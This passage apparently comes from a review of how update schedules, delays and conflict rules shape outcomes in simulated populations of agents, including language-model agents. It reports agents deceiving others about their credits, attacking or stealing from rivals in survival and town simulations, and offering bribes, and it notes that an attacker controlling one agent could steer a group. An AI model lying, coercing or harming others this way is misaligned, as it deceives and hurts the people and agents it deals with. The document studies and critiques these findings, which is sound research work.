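On the regular grid, asynchronous updating lowers cooperation by only 1.5 percentage points on average, although it eliminates cooperation at b = 1.85 in the original model. In the third row, it increases cooperation eightfold. Grilo and Correia conclude that asynchrony harms cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma only on highly regular networks where players copy without error. They expect it to help in general, because real networks are seldom regular and real imitators make mistakes. That expectation is reasonable for populations that learn by imitation, but the results are weak evidence about agents that plan or negotiate. The fourth row also shows how much the effect depends on whether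 scores are summed or averaged.

Grilo and Correia also consider strict one-at-a-time updating as artificial as full synchrony, because it assumes that every event is instantaneous and that everyone affected learns of it before acting. In *Timing matters*, Radax and Rengs (2010) applied the lessons of this literature to agent-based models in general, using Schelling's segregation model as one of two examples.

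### Once per period, or once on average?

Two asynchronous simulations can produce different results if they activate agents on different schedules. *Effects of Interaction Topology and Activation Regime in Several Multi-Agent Systems* (Axtell, 2000) compares two common schedules. Under uniform activation, every agent acts exactly once per period. Under random activation, the simulator picks agents at random, so each acts once per period on average, but some act several times and others not at all. For example, if the simulator picks two of 100 agents in each of 1,000 periods, the average agent gets 20 turns, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A few agents will get fewer than 12 turns and a few more than 28.

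Switching from random to uniform activation reversed a result in Axtell's model of how firms form. Its agents join firms, decide how hard to work, and leave when they find something better. In data on American companies, the growth rates of large firms vary less than those of small ones. The spread is roughly proportional to firm size to the power −1/6, so a firm 64 times as large has half the spread. Random activation reproduced this relationship closely. Uniform activation produced a power of about +1/6, which gives the larger firm twice the spread of the smaller one.

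Axtell attributes the reversal to how firms decline. Under uniform activation, every worker in a failing firm reconsiders whether to stay once per period, so after the first few leave, the rest soon follow and a large firm shrinks quickly. Under random activation, some workers don't reconsider until the decline is well under way, so the departures are more spread out. Both versions used the same agents and rules. Without real data for comparison, Axtell could not have told from the simulation which schedule to believe.

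Elsewhere the two schedules made a smaller difference. Axtell describes an attempt to reproduce, in Sugarscape, Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Axelrod's program used random activation and Sugarscape used uniform activation. The results looked alike but did not match statistically until the researchers switched Sugarscape to random activation.

Uniform activation can also make two agents correlated because of the schedule alone, if one always acts just before the other. Shuffling the order prevents this, but Axtell found that moving a quarter of the agents to random places in the list gave only about half of them a new neighbour in the order. Giving 90% of them two new neighbours took more moves than there were agents, so it is better to redraw the whole order each period.

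### When two agents want the same place

A simulator also needs a rule for conflicts. In *Robustness of Multi-agent Models*, Belgacem and Fatès varied this rule and the updating scheme together, using turmites, simple memoryless agents that wander over a grid and react to the cell they are on. They tested nine variations of the simulation while keeping the turmites' own rules fixed. They observed three kinds of collaboration between turmites and concluded that how a simulator updates its agents is a key choice, along with how it defines their behaviour.

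Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, measured how the conflict rule changes the effect of order. They set up eight situations with six agents each, fixed what every agent intended to do, and fed the intentions to the simulator in all 720 possible orders under each of five rules, for a total of 28,800 trials. When the simulator carried out moves one by one, the same six intentions produced up to six different arrangements. Under the other four rules, the simulator processes all requests together before anyone moves. With priorities fixed in advance, each of these rules gave a single arrangement whatever the order.

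A rule that removes the effect of order can still be a bad rule. The researchers ran longer tests with scripted agents and a limit of 24 ticks, and counted how many agents ended at their goals.

| What happens when agents claim the same place | Six agents, one doorway | Four agents visiting a shared centre |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets it | 31% | 0% |
| Moves happen one by one | 90% | 100% |
| The lowest-numbered agent gets it | 92% | 100% |
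| The agent with the best random ticket gets it | 90% | 100% |
| Priority rotates | 89% | 100% |

The first rule treats all agents exactly the same and leaves them stuck, much like the pair in Altmann and colleagues' doorway. A tester who used it could easily blame the agents for a jam that the simulator caused.

The order of actions doesn't matter if the agents never compete. Chen and colleagues also went back to 30 recorded runs of language-model agents, with 6 to 23 agents in each. The moments they could reconstruct contained 5,379 decisions, of which only 150 were moves. No two agents made valid claims on the same place, so all five rules gave identical positions. A tester can therefore check the log for conflicts before worrying about the order of actions.

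### Language-model agents that act together or in turn

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) creates such conflicts on purpose, using a classic puzzle from computer science. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. Language models played the philosophers, and each saw only its own two forks and its own hunger and meals. The researchers ran each condition 20 or 30 times, with all philosophers acting simultaneously or one at a time.

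| Model | Deadlocked runs, simultaneous | Deadlocked runs, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

Taking turns eliminated deadlock in three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked no less often, but this was because it often chose to wait when acting one at a time. Those runs reached the 30-step limit without enough meals, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. The figures for simultaneous action also need some caution, because a run counts as deadlocked the first time all forks are taken and no philosopher has two, even if the philosophers might have put their forks down a moment later.

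In the simultaneous condition, no model deadlocked less often than random choices did. This is what the server example suggests, because copies of one model tend to reason alike and reach for the same fork. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most. Adding a paragraph to its instructions that told philosophers to wait a turn or two at random before grabbing a fork cut deadlocks from 90% to zero in 20 runs. This is the same remedy as letting the servers' users act with a probability below 1, and it also slows the group down. The philosophers ate 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73 when the instructions told odd- and even-numbered philosophers to pick up different forks first, which also prevented every deadlock.

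When the philosophers exchanged a single round of messages before each action, the deadlock rate was still 87%, but three rounds eliminated deadlocks. In a single round, all the philosophers write at once without seeing the others' messages, so the messages are themselves simultaneous moves. With three rounds, they can respond to one another before they act.

### The advantage of going first

When agents answer at different speeds, the fastest may win by being first. The main evidence for this comes from a market simulated by Microsoft. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which each customer has an assistant agent that searches for businesses, writes to them, and pays for one of the offers it receives. Other agents represent the businesses. All the agents run as separate programs that send requests to a central server and collect messages when they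 arrive. The customers are invented, as are the businesses, which are Mexican restaurants and building contractors. Markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran every experiment five times.

Bansal and colleagues tested for bias using three identical businesses. A business's place in the search results made little difference to the strongest models, but every model strongly favoured the offer that arrived first. Assistants accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, though in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, it was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%).

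Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell, but the bias test does not establish this by itself. If the businesses were identical, the first offer was as good as any later one, and an assistant that took it lost nothing and saved time. Showing that speed beats quality would require later offers to be better than the first. Some indirect evidence comes from raising the number of search results from 3 to 100, which reduced the value that customers got out of the market by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that more contacts bring in more poor offers early on and that assistants accept them, but they did not separate this from the difficulty of reading a long list. No one in the market learned from experience either, so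 customers never changed the instructions of an assistant that kept buying in haste.

Speaking order can have a similar effect in a discussion. In *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the safety of agent systems depends on how the agents interact, agents spoke one after another before a decision to approve or reject. Changing only the order of speakers moved the approval rate of a small model, Llama 3B, from about 37% to 96%. The rates for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters still shifted by at least 21 percentage points. Agents using the larger models agreed with one another more closely, and the first speaker still framed the discussion.

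Responding faster does not always improve results much, however. *Four Bridges* (2026) measured the effect of speed in a game about deception, in which agents play either informed or uninformed roles, act whenever they are ready, and can end up in a food room or a "death room". GPT-5.6 Terra, the fastest model, typically responded in 2.4 seconds and got 13 turns in a typical run, while Grok 4.6, the slowest, took 8.7 seconds and got 4. Yet uninformed agents entered the death room in 33% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 39% with Grok 4.6 and 25% with the second-fastest model. In Wang and colleagues' shooting game, by contrast, where coins and opponents keep moving, a slow model lost most of its score.

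### What delay does to cooperation between language models

Slow agents both act less often and act on older information, and Wang and colleagues could not separate the two effects. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) kept the frequency of action constant. Two language-model agents played a continuous version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 simulated seconds and made a new choice every second, regardless of the delay. A change of strategy took effect and became visible to the opponent only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The researchers told the agents about the delay and asked them only to maximise their own reward.

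Cooperation was highest without delay, fell sharply with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Both models tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, showed this U shape. Exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other still cooperates, rose and then fell as the delay increased. Mutual defection hardly changed.

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the two halves of the curve separately. With no delay, a defector faces immediate retaliation, so defecting brings no advantage. With a delay of a few seconds, defecting is advantageous for a while, and one agent even took the lack of retaliation as a sign of its opponent's patience and defected again. A long delay makes defecting still more tempting, but retaliation comes so late that long chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation are less likely to form within the minute.

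The evidence for this account is thin. The researchers did only ten runs per delay and gave both agents the same personality, highly agreeable and quick to forgive, which may well be why cooperation recovers. They reproduced the U shape with a simple program, but only for some settings of its two parameters. The program usually copies its opponent's last move and otherwise defects with a probability that grows with the delay. The U shape also partly conflicts with Huberman and Glance's result, where more delay always meant more cooperation. Their players copied successful neighbours and could not plan to exploit anyone, so a delay only slowed the spread of defection, whereas an agent that knows about the delay can use it to exploit its opponent.

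## What have simulated populations of language-model agents done?

The simulated town that Xie and colleagues sped up comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues at Stanford let agents plan their days, remember events and talk to each other. In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera ran large populations of agents in the video game Minecraft for four hours and saw them take on different roles and spread cultural norms, including religion. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence World* that both projects used models from a single vendor. More recent experiments change one thing at a time, such as the model or whether agents can talk before they act, which gives a tester a better idea of what causes a group result.

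### How pairs of agents settle on a name

The simplest of these experiments is a naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, gave 24 agents a list of ten letters. The simulator repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. Each agent remembered only its own last five games. Its instructions described a game between two players and never mentioned a population, so an agent that had met five different partners read its memory as a record of games with a single partner.

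All agents in a run used the same model. The researchers tried four models, and populations of each agreed on a single letter. With three of the models, they agreed within 15 population rounds, a unit of time that scales with the number of agents. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from the whole alphabet.

The simulator activates one pair of agents at a time, so the population updates asynchronously. But the agents do not act at their own pace, so a slow model is at no disadvantage.

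A convention needs at least two agents, so a test of one agent could not show one. But such a test would have predicted which letter won when the whole alphabet was available. Populations always settled on A, which agents with empty memories already preferred. The result was surprising when the only options were Q and M. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) give the raw counts in the preprint of the same paper.

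| Model | Agents with no memory that chose M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

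None of the models had a statistically significant preference when its memory was empty. Yet both newer Llama models ended on M every time.

### Where the bias comes from

Ashery and colleagues traced the effect in Llama 3.1 game by game. After a match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to the other letter 97.3% of the time. If agents followed these two habits without exception, the population would never agree. Two mismatched agents would just trade letters, like the two agents that kept swapping servers, and the number of agents on each letter would stay the same. The outcome therefore depends on the exceptions, and most of those come after two mismatches in a row:

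1. One agent plays Q and meets M, so it switches to M. Its next partner plays Q. Strict copying would take the agent back to Q, but it stays with M 54.9% of the time.
2. Another agent plays M and meets Q, so it switches to Q. Its next partner plays M. This agent stays with Q only 15.2% of the time.
3. M therefore gains more agents from these exceptions than Q does. By the third game, agents choose M 56.3% of the time. After that they meet M more often, which makes them still more likely to choose it.

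The agents had an individual bias, but only in how they reacted to certain memories. A tester could have found it by giving one agent made-up memories. But that test would not show how often each memory occurs in play, which depends on the other agents. In the second game, Llama 3.1 agents chose Q slightly more often than M, so a tester who relied on that result would have predicted the wrong winner.

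The evidence for collective bias is weaker in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its runs split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Overturning either letter also took the same number of agents. Even Llama 3 did not show a clear bias for every pair of letters. With F and J, 24 of its 40 runs settled on F, which could easily be chance.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned about the naming game from their training data, and that the results would look the same if they had. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the direction and strength of the bias differ from model to model, which is hard to explain by leakage alone. In a test reported in the preprint, they also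 replaced the letters with random six-character strings that there was no reason to expect any model to prefer, and biased agreement still appeared.

Leakage of published papers into training data could well explain why agents copy each other so readily, which weakens the claim that conventions arise spontaneously. It explains much less about which name the agents settle on. Leakage also matters less for testing than for social science, because an agent that learned a habit from those papers will still have that habit when deployed.

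### How many stubborn agents does it take?

Ashery and colleagues measured how stable a convention is by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then introducing agents that always played the other letter. If there were enough of these committed agents, all the other agents switched to their letter; otherwise, both letters stayed in use.

The last two columns of the table give the thresholds, which range from 2% to 67% of the population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q for M with no committed agents, but ten of 24 had to be committed to Q before the rest abandoned M. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

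Llama 3's low numbers call for some caution because the researchers ran each of its conditions only three times and used different settings. Its populations had 48 agents with a memory of three games, while the others had 24 agents with a memory of five. A shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn, because each agent remembers fewer games that support it. The difference between the two directions is more reliable, since both used the same settings. It also means that an attacker who controls one agent may be able to push a population towards a choice it already favours, even if the population strongly resists being pushed the other way.

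### Agents that can run out of energy

Agents in the naming game could lose only points. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested language-model agents that could die, using a version of Sugarscape. The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid. Each agent uses 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stand still, gains 50 from an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to produce another agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their instructions list these options but set no goal.

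According to the paper, each agent sees a patch of 5 by 5 cells around itself and can send messages within 7 by 7. But the paper's example prompt lists energy sources and agents three cells away, outside the 5 by 5 patch, and gives the total number of agents in the world. Some of the agents evidently had more than local information.

The most widely quoted result comes from a simulation with only two agents, which start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had six trials and that GPT-4o attacked in five of them.

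When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. They take this as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a survival instinct rather than strategic play. An explanation that fits at least as well is that the model continues whatever kind of story the prompt suggests, and the added sentence changed the story. With six trials per condition, a difference this large would also occur by chance about 8% of the time. The paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive does not fit its data, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

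A test with two agents is enough to show whether one will attack the other. Another of the experiments needed only one agent. Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure, and GPT-4o obeyed in 100% of trials when the path was safe but in 33% when a lethal poison zone lay in the way.

Longer runs with up to 60 agents showed the effects that need a larger population. When energy was concentrated in two areas, the agents formed two separate groups, and at times most members of a group moved in the same direction. The researchers describe these groups as something like cultures with their own norms. However, agents heading for the same energy will move in the same direction even if they ignore each other. Repeating the runs with messages switched off would help show whether group norms or the location of the energy explains the shared movement.

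These agents act in time steps, so they do not lose a turn by thinking for longer. Masumori and Ikegami do not specify whether agents within a step decide from the same snapshot or one after another. In the two-agent trials, this activation schedule may determine which agent dies if both try to attack.

### When helping the group drains it

Thinking does have a price in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026). Five agents, each using a different small model, earn energy by answering exam questions and pay for every token (a word or piece of a word) that they generate. The cost of a call to the model is

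C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model in billions of parameters. An answer of 5,000 tokens costs a 4-billion-parameter model 150 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 225. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. An agent with no energy left shuts down until another agent donates some.

Each run has 30 rounds, and each round offers 12 questions, called jobs. The agents first recommend actions to one another. Each then decides without seeing the others' final choices, so the agents update synchronously. Agents that solve the same job split the reward.

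The researchers ran two versions five times each, changing only one instruction. Agents had to maximise their own energy in the competitive version and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative version.

Competitive agents never donated. The three smaller models earned more energy than they spent and lasted all 30 rounds, while the two larger ones shut down in every run, after 14 and 5 active rounds on average. Cooperative agents donated often, mostly to revive the two larger models, which received 59 donations over the five runs. This kept them active for 19 and 10 rounds, but they earned back less than half of the energy they spent, so most of each donation was lost. The most generous donor, Gemma4-E4B, spent 29% of its actions on donations and shut down in two of the five runs. On average, none of the five cooperative agents earned as much energy as it spent.

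The agents did worse at building up energy when their instructions told them to build it up together. Donating energy to revive a member that has shut down looks like a sensible way to help, and the harm appears only in the group's total energy. This is close to Altmann and colleagues' narrower definition of emergence, in which every local specification holds but the global one fails. Testing a single agent could not have revealed the harm, because a lone agent has nobody to donate to.

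Testing a single agent also cannot reveal collisions, in which several agents pick the same job. There were about 21 collisions per run without the discussion phase, compared with 12.8 in the ordinary competitive version and 8.6 in the cooperative one. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discussion is vital to coordination.

Much of the difference probably comes from how many agents were still running. Five agents choosing among 12 jobs at random would collide about 21 times in 30 rounds, four agents about 13 times and three agents about 7 times. The ordinary competitive version had only 3.6 active agents on average, because the larger models kept shutting down. Skipping the discussion saved energy, which raised the average to 4.4. In another variant, where larger models used no more energy per token than smaller ones, all five agents stayed active and discussed every round, yet they collided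 19 or 20 times. Discussion may have reduced collisions, but by less than the difference in the raw counts.

The agents could pay 10 units to sabotage a job, but only one model ever did, four times in all and only when competing. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn, though, so the agent gave up much more than 10 units. The researchers tested five small models with five runs per setting, and they present their findings as possible dynamics to investigate further.

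### Five towns that differ in the model

Emergence World is a much larger and less controlled experiment. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI built a town with more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools that let agents move, send messages, write blogs, vote and so on. Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also pass laws if 70% of them agree. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the agents have tools that let them do all three.

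The researchers ran five of these towns for 15 days. All had the same ten roles, starting resources and rules. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Violations as a share of actions | Votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
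| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | Few proposals, mostly approved | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Gemini 4.2%, GPT-5-mini 0.5%, Grok 0.4%, Claude 0.04% | Most of all, close to 55% in favour | 15 |

The reported number of crimes differs between sources. The paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 violations for the mixed town. Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*, reports 352 crimes for that town, 683 for Gemini's, 183 for Grok's and 2 for GPT-5-mini's. The paper also gives two different arson counts for one agent, 28 and 56. Errors of this size would not explain the large differences between towns, but they might explain smaller ones.

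Every agent in the Grok town was dead within four days, but crime was not necessarily the cause. Gemini's town had a higher rate of violations and lost nobody, while the GPT-5-mini agents died with almost no crime because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to do what they needed to survive. Agents in this world die only when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so physical attacks cannot kill them directly. Theft and arson can make it harder to recharge, but the researchers do not separate these effects from neglect.

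The voting figures are also hard to interpret. Akkil and colleagues regard more than 85% approval as rubber-stamping, and the Claude town exceeded that rate. But a proposal there passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. If voting closed at that point, the remaining three agents could not vote against it, and the approval rate would look high even with some dissent.

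The researchers use eleven indicators to describe a town: votes, survival, crimes, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the distribution and exchange of credits, new constitutional articles, deception and similar offences, and newly created tools. The towns rank differently depending on the indicator. The mixed town lost seven of its ten agents, yet it came first in places visited, tools used and public writing.

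The researchers ran each configuration several times but report only one representative run per town. They say the general pattern was the same each time but the numbers varied, and they don't say by how much. They also suggest that the first week may be enough to predict how a town will turn out, but this is still a guess, because they report one run per town and two of the five towns were dead within that week.

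The models were not clearly matched either. The researchers chose cheap versions to afford 15 days of continuous use. All but Claude Sonnet 4.6 of the four models have labels such as "Fast", "Flash" or "mini", and the Grok agents ran in a mode without reasoning. Better versions might behave quite differently.

The prompts also encouraged some of the misbehaviour. Agents were told that punching or intimidating others could restore their influence, although they were also told that violence was criminal. The "conflict mediator" was instructed to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. All the towns used the same prompts, so these cannot explain the differences between models, but they make the crime figures a poor guide to how often such agents would misbehave elsewhere.

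Emergence AI also has a commercial interest, since it builds agent systems. It ends its post by calling for formally verified safety architectures, although the experiment did not compare towns with and without them.

### What changed in mixed company

The mixed town provides the best evidence for a group effect, because the same models also ran in single-model towns. Grok's violation rate fell from 4.6% in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, where three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the other agents, most of which rarely broke the rules, restrained the Grok agents.

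That may be right, but the agents' roles changed as well as the agents around them. In the all-Grok town, the violence began with the intelligence specialist, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist. In the mixed town, Gemini agents were the mediator and the strategist, and Grok agents were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. A fairer comparison would set those three Grok agents against the agents with the same roles in the all-Grok town. Roles are unlikely to explain everything, since the risk researcher in the all-Grok town had a rate of 3.6% without any special instruction to fight. The researchers could settle the question by rotating the models through the roles.

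They also suggest that the mixed town's population may have developed some restraint, because its crime curve rose quickly and then levelled off. Emergence AI's post links the plateau to the deaths of seven agents, which is a simpler explanation. Two Gemini agents had committed 91% of the violations, so the curve depended heavily on what happened to them.

Claude's rate instead rose from zero to 0.04%. In the log, all three violations came from one agent, the risk researcher, which had committed none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. On day 10 of the mixed run, after a Gemini agent burned down the risk researcher's home, the researcher threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than like learning a norm, although the post describes it as agents adopting coercive tactics from their peers. A tester could probably provoke the same response in a single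 agent by simulating the arson, but only if they thought to do so.

The town's clock follows New York time, and agents act in turns. The researchers do not report how the platform decides whose turn it is, so it is unclear to what extent each agent acted at its own pace. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions, more than three times as many as the three Grok agents. Early deaths, faster turns, or both could explain the difference. Expressing violations as a share of actions partly corrects for it, but an agent that acts more often also gives the others more to react to.

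### The town without crime had the most verified lies

Lies are harder to find than violence or theft because agents tell them in ordinary speech, not through a special tool that leaves a record. Akkil and colleagues therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against the record of credits, votes and other events.

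| Town | Flags | Verified deception | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all 18 verified cases in the Claude town, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, when the record showed that it still had some. In the 11 declared experiments, agents also made false statements, but they had announced that they were studying how others would react to them. The researchers counted these separately because it is debatable whether they are violations.

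The audit shows that agents in a town with no crimes can still lie a good deal, but it does not show that Claude agents lie more than the others. All ten Claude agents survived for 15 days, so they had far more opportunities to lie than the Grok agents, who were gone in four days. A single false plea sent to five agents counts as five flags, and the researchers estimate that the Claude town's 29 flags come from about six episodes. Claims about credits are also easy to check, whereas half of the flags in Gemini's town concerned stories that could not be checked against any record. The judge was a Gemini model, which may have made it more lenient towards Gemini's town.

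The two Claude agents in the mixed town told none of the verified lies. The classifier flagged them four times, but each time they had made a genuine offer of credits for a vote, which is a different offence from lying. With so few agents this could be chance, or begging may work better in a town where the others are willing to give.

The check against the records showed that half of the flags in the Grok town were false alarms. Across the towns, some of the false alarms were true reports of thefts and fires that the classifier had mistaken for inventions. Grok agents made about 25 offers to trade votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns the researchers could confirm only two vote trades and no bribe that was both paid and acted on.

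## How can emergent behaviour be measured?

Emergence World's eleven indicators ranked the same five towns in different orders, but they at least let a tester compare the towns. Most studies of language-model populations offer less. La Malfa and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour and found that only a few defined a clear way to measure it. The others described what happened and reported the most notable episodes. In Project Sid, for example, the researchers ran the agents for a long time and then wrote up the interesting things the agents did.

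La Malfa and colleagues also present the opposing view that biologists and economists have long studied emergence by watching flocks, ant colonies and markets. Watching is a good way to find behaviour worth testing. But a tester who has to decide whether a new version of a system is safer than the old one needs a numerical measure, preferably one whose value would be different if the agents did not affect each other.

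### Comparing the group with its members alone

The simplest measure is the difference between what a population does and what the same agents do alone. This expresses Altmann and colleagues' pass-or-fail comparison as a number. In the naming game, for example, Llama 3 chose M about half the time alone and every time as a population.

This comparison needs more than one group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied group size in a coordination game. They found that interaction could amplify a bias that single agents already had, create a new one, or override the model's own preference. The effect of size was non-linear and differed between models, so a test with ten agents may not reliably predict how a hundred will behave.

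The comparison can also show that an apparent group effect is not real. If agents discuss what percentage of the Earth's surface is water and all end up near 71, they may have persuaded each other, or each may have known the answer from the start. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) separates the two by giving the agents different starting opinions and measuring the slope of the final opinion against the starting one. If the agents average their opinions, a group that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher, so the slope is 1. If they settle on the model's own answer wherever they start, the slope is 0. On the water question, the slope was 0.00 for Qwen, 0.07 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, but 1.01 for both DeepSeek and Gemini. All four models that Yang tested on debatable subjects, such as remote work, averaged their opinions. Gemini's agents did so even on whether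 the Earth is flat.

A test of one agent can predict a group result, provided the test closely imitates the situation the agent will face in the group. Yang measured how far an agent moves its opinion when it reads the opinion of one neighbour. DeepSeek moved the most and Claude the least. Yet when six agents debated in ordinary prose, Claude's groups nearly agreed, and DeepSeek's stayed far apart. Showing one agent the written arguments of a whole group gave a better prediction. Across 16 models, the more an agent yielded to these arguments, the closer together the opinions in its model's groups ended up (a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread).

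### One number for the whole group

Physicists describe a magnet by the average direction of its atoms, and the same idea works for opinions. If each agent's opinion oᵢ lies between −1 and +1, the net opinion of N agents is

n = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oN) / N

A value near +1 or −1 means consensus. A value near 0 is ambiguous, because the group may have split into two convinced camps or its members may hardly care. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, therefore add a second number, conviction, which is the average of the squared opinions:

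c = (o₁² + o₂² + … + oN²) / N

If half the agents hold +1 and half hold −1, then n = 0 and c = 1. If half hold +0.2 and half hold −0.2, n is again 0, but c is only 0.04.

Such numbers take little computation, so a tester can calculate them at every step and see when a group changes as well as where it ends up. They do not show why the group changed, because agents that have never interacted will all score n = 1 if they come from the same model and that model tends to choose +1. The tester also has to know in advance which opinion to track.

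### Information that only the whole group holds

Information theory offers a measure that does not depend on the meaning of the agents' choices. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The sum is over all combinations of values, p is the probability of each combination, and the result is in bits. It is 0 if the variables are independent, and 1 if X determines the outcome of a fair coin toss Y.

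Two robots that meet in a corridor show how a pair can carry information that neither member has. Each swerves to its own left or right at random. They pass if both pick left or both pick right, and collide otherwise. If we write the choices as bits, with 0 for left and 1 for right, the collision is the parity of the two bits, which is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ.

1. Suppose you know only that the first robot chose left. The second robot is equally likely to choose either side, so the chance of a collision is still one half. The first bit gives 0 bits of information about the collision.
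2. By the same argument, the second bit alone gives 0 bits.
3. Together, the two choices settle the matter, so the pair gives 1 bit.

Information that is available only from several parts together is called synergy. Its opposite is redundancy. If both robots always made the same choice, either one would reveal everything about the other's choice, and looking at both would add nothing. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the parts carry synergy about an outcome that matters for the task. The method they recommend, partial information decomposition, splits the total into four pieces:

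I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

The data determine only three quantities: the information from X₁, from X₂ and from both together. These give three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of the unknowns. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information from X₁ and from X₂.

The measured synergy depends on the method chosen. For example, if Y is 1 only when two random bits are both 1, each bit alone gives 0.311 bits of information about Y, and together they give 0.811. With the common rule, redundancy is 0.311 and synergy is 0.5. Riedl and Rosas also work through a stricter method, which counts only the information about Y in a signal that reveals nothing about either bit alone, and it gives a synergy of 0.311. Two researchers could therefore report different amounts of emergence from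 identical data. The full decomposition is also impractical for six or more agents, because the number of pieces grows too fast, so studies of larger groups usually analyse pairs instead.

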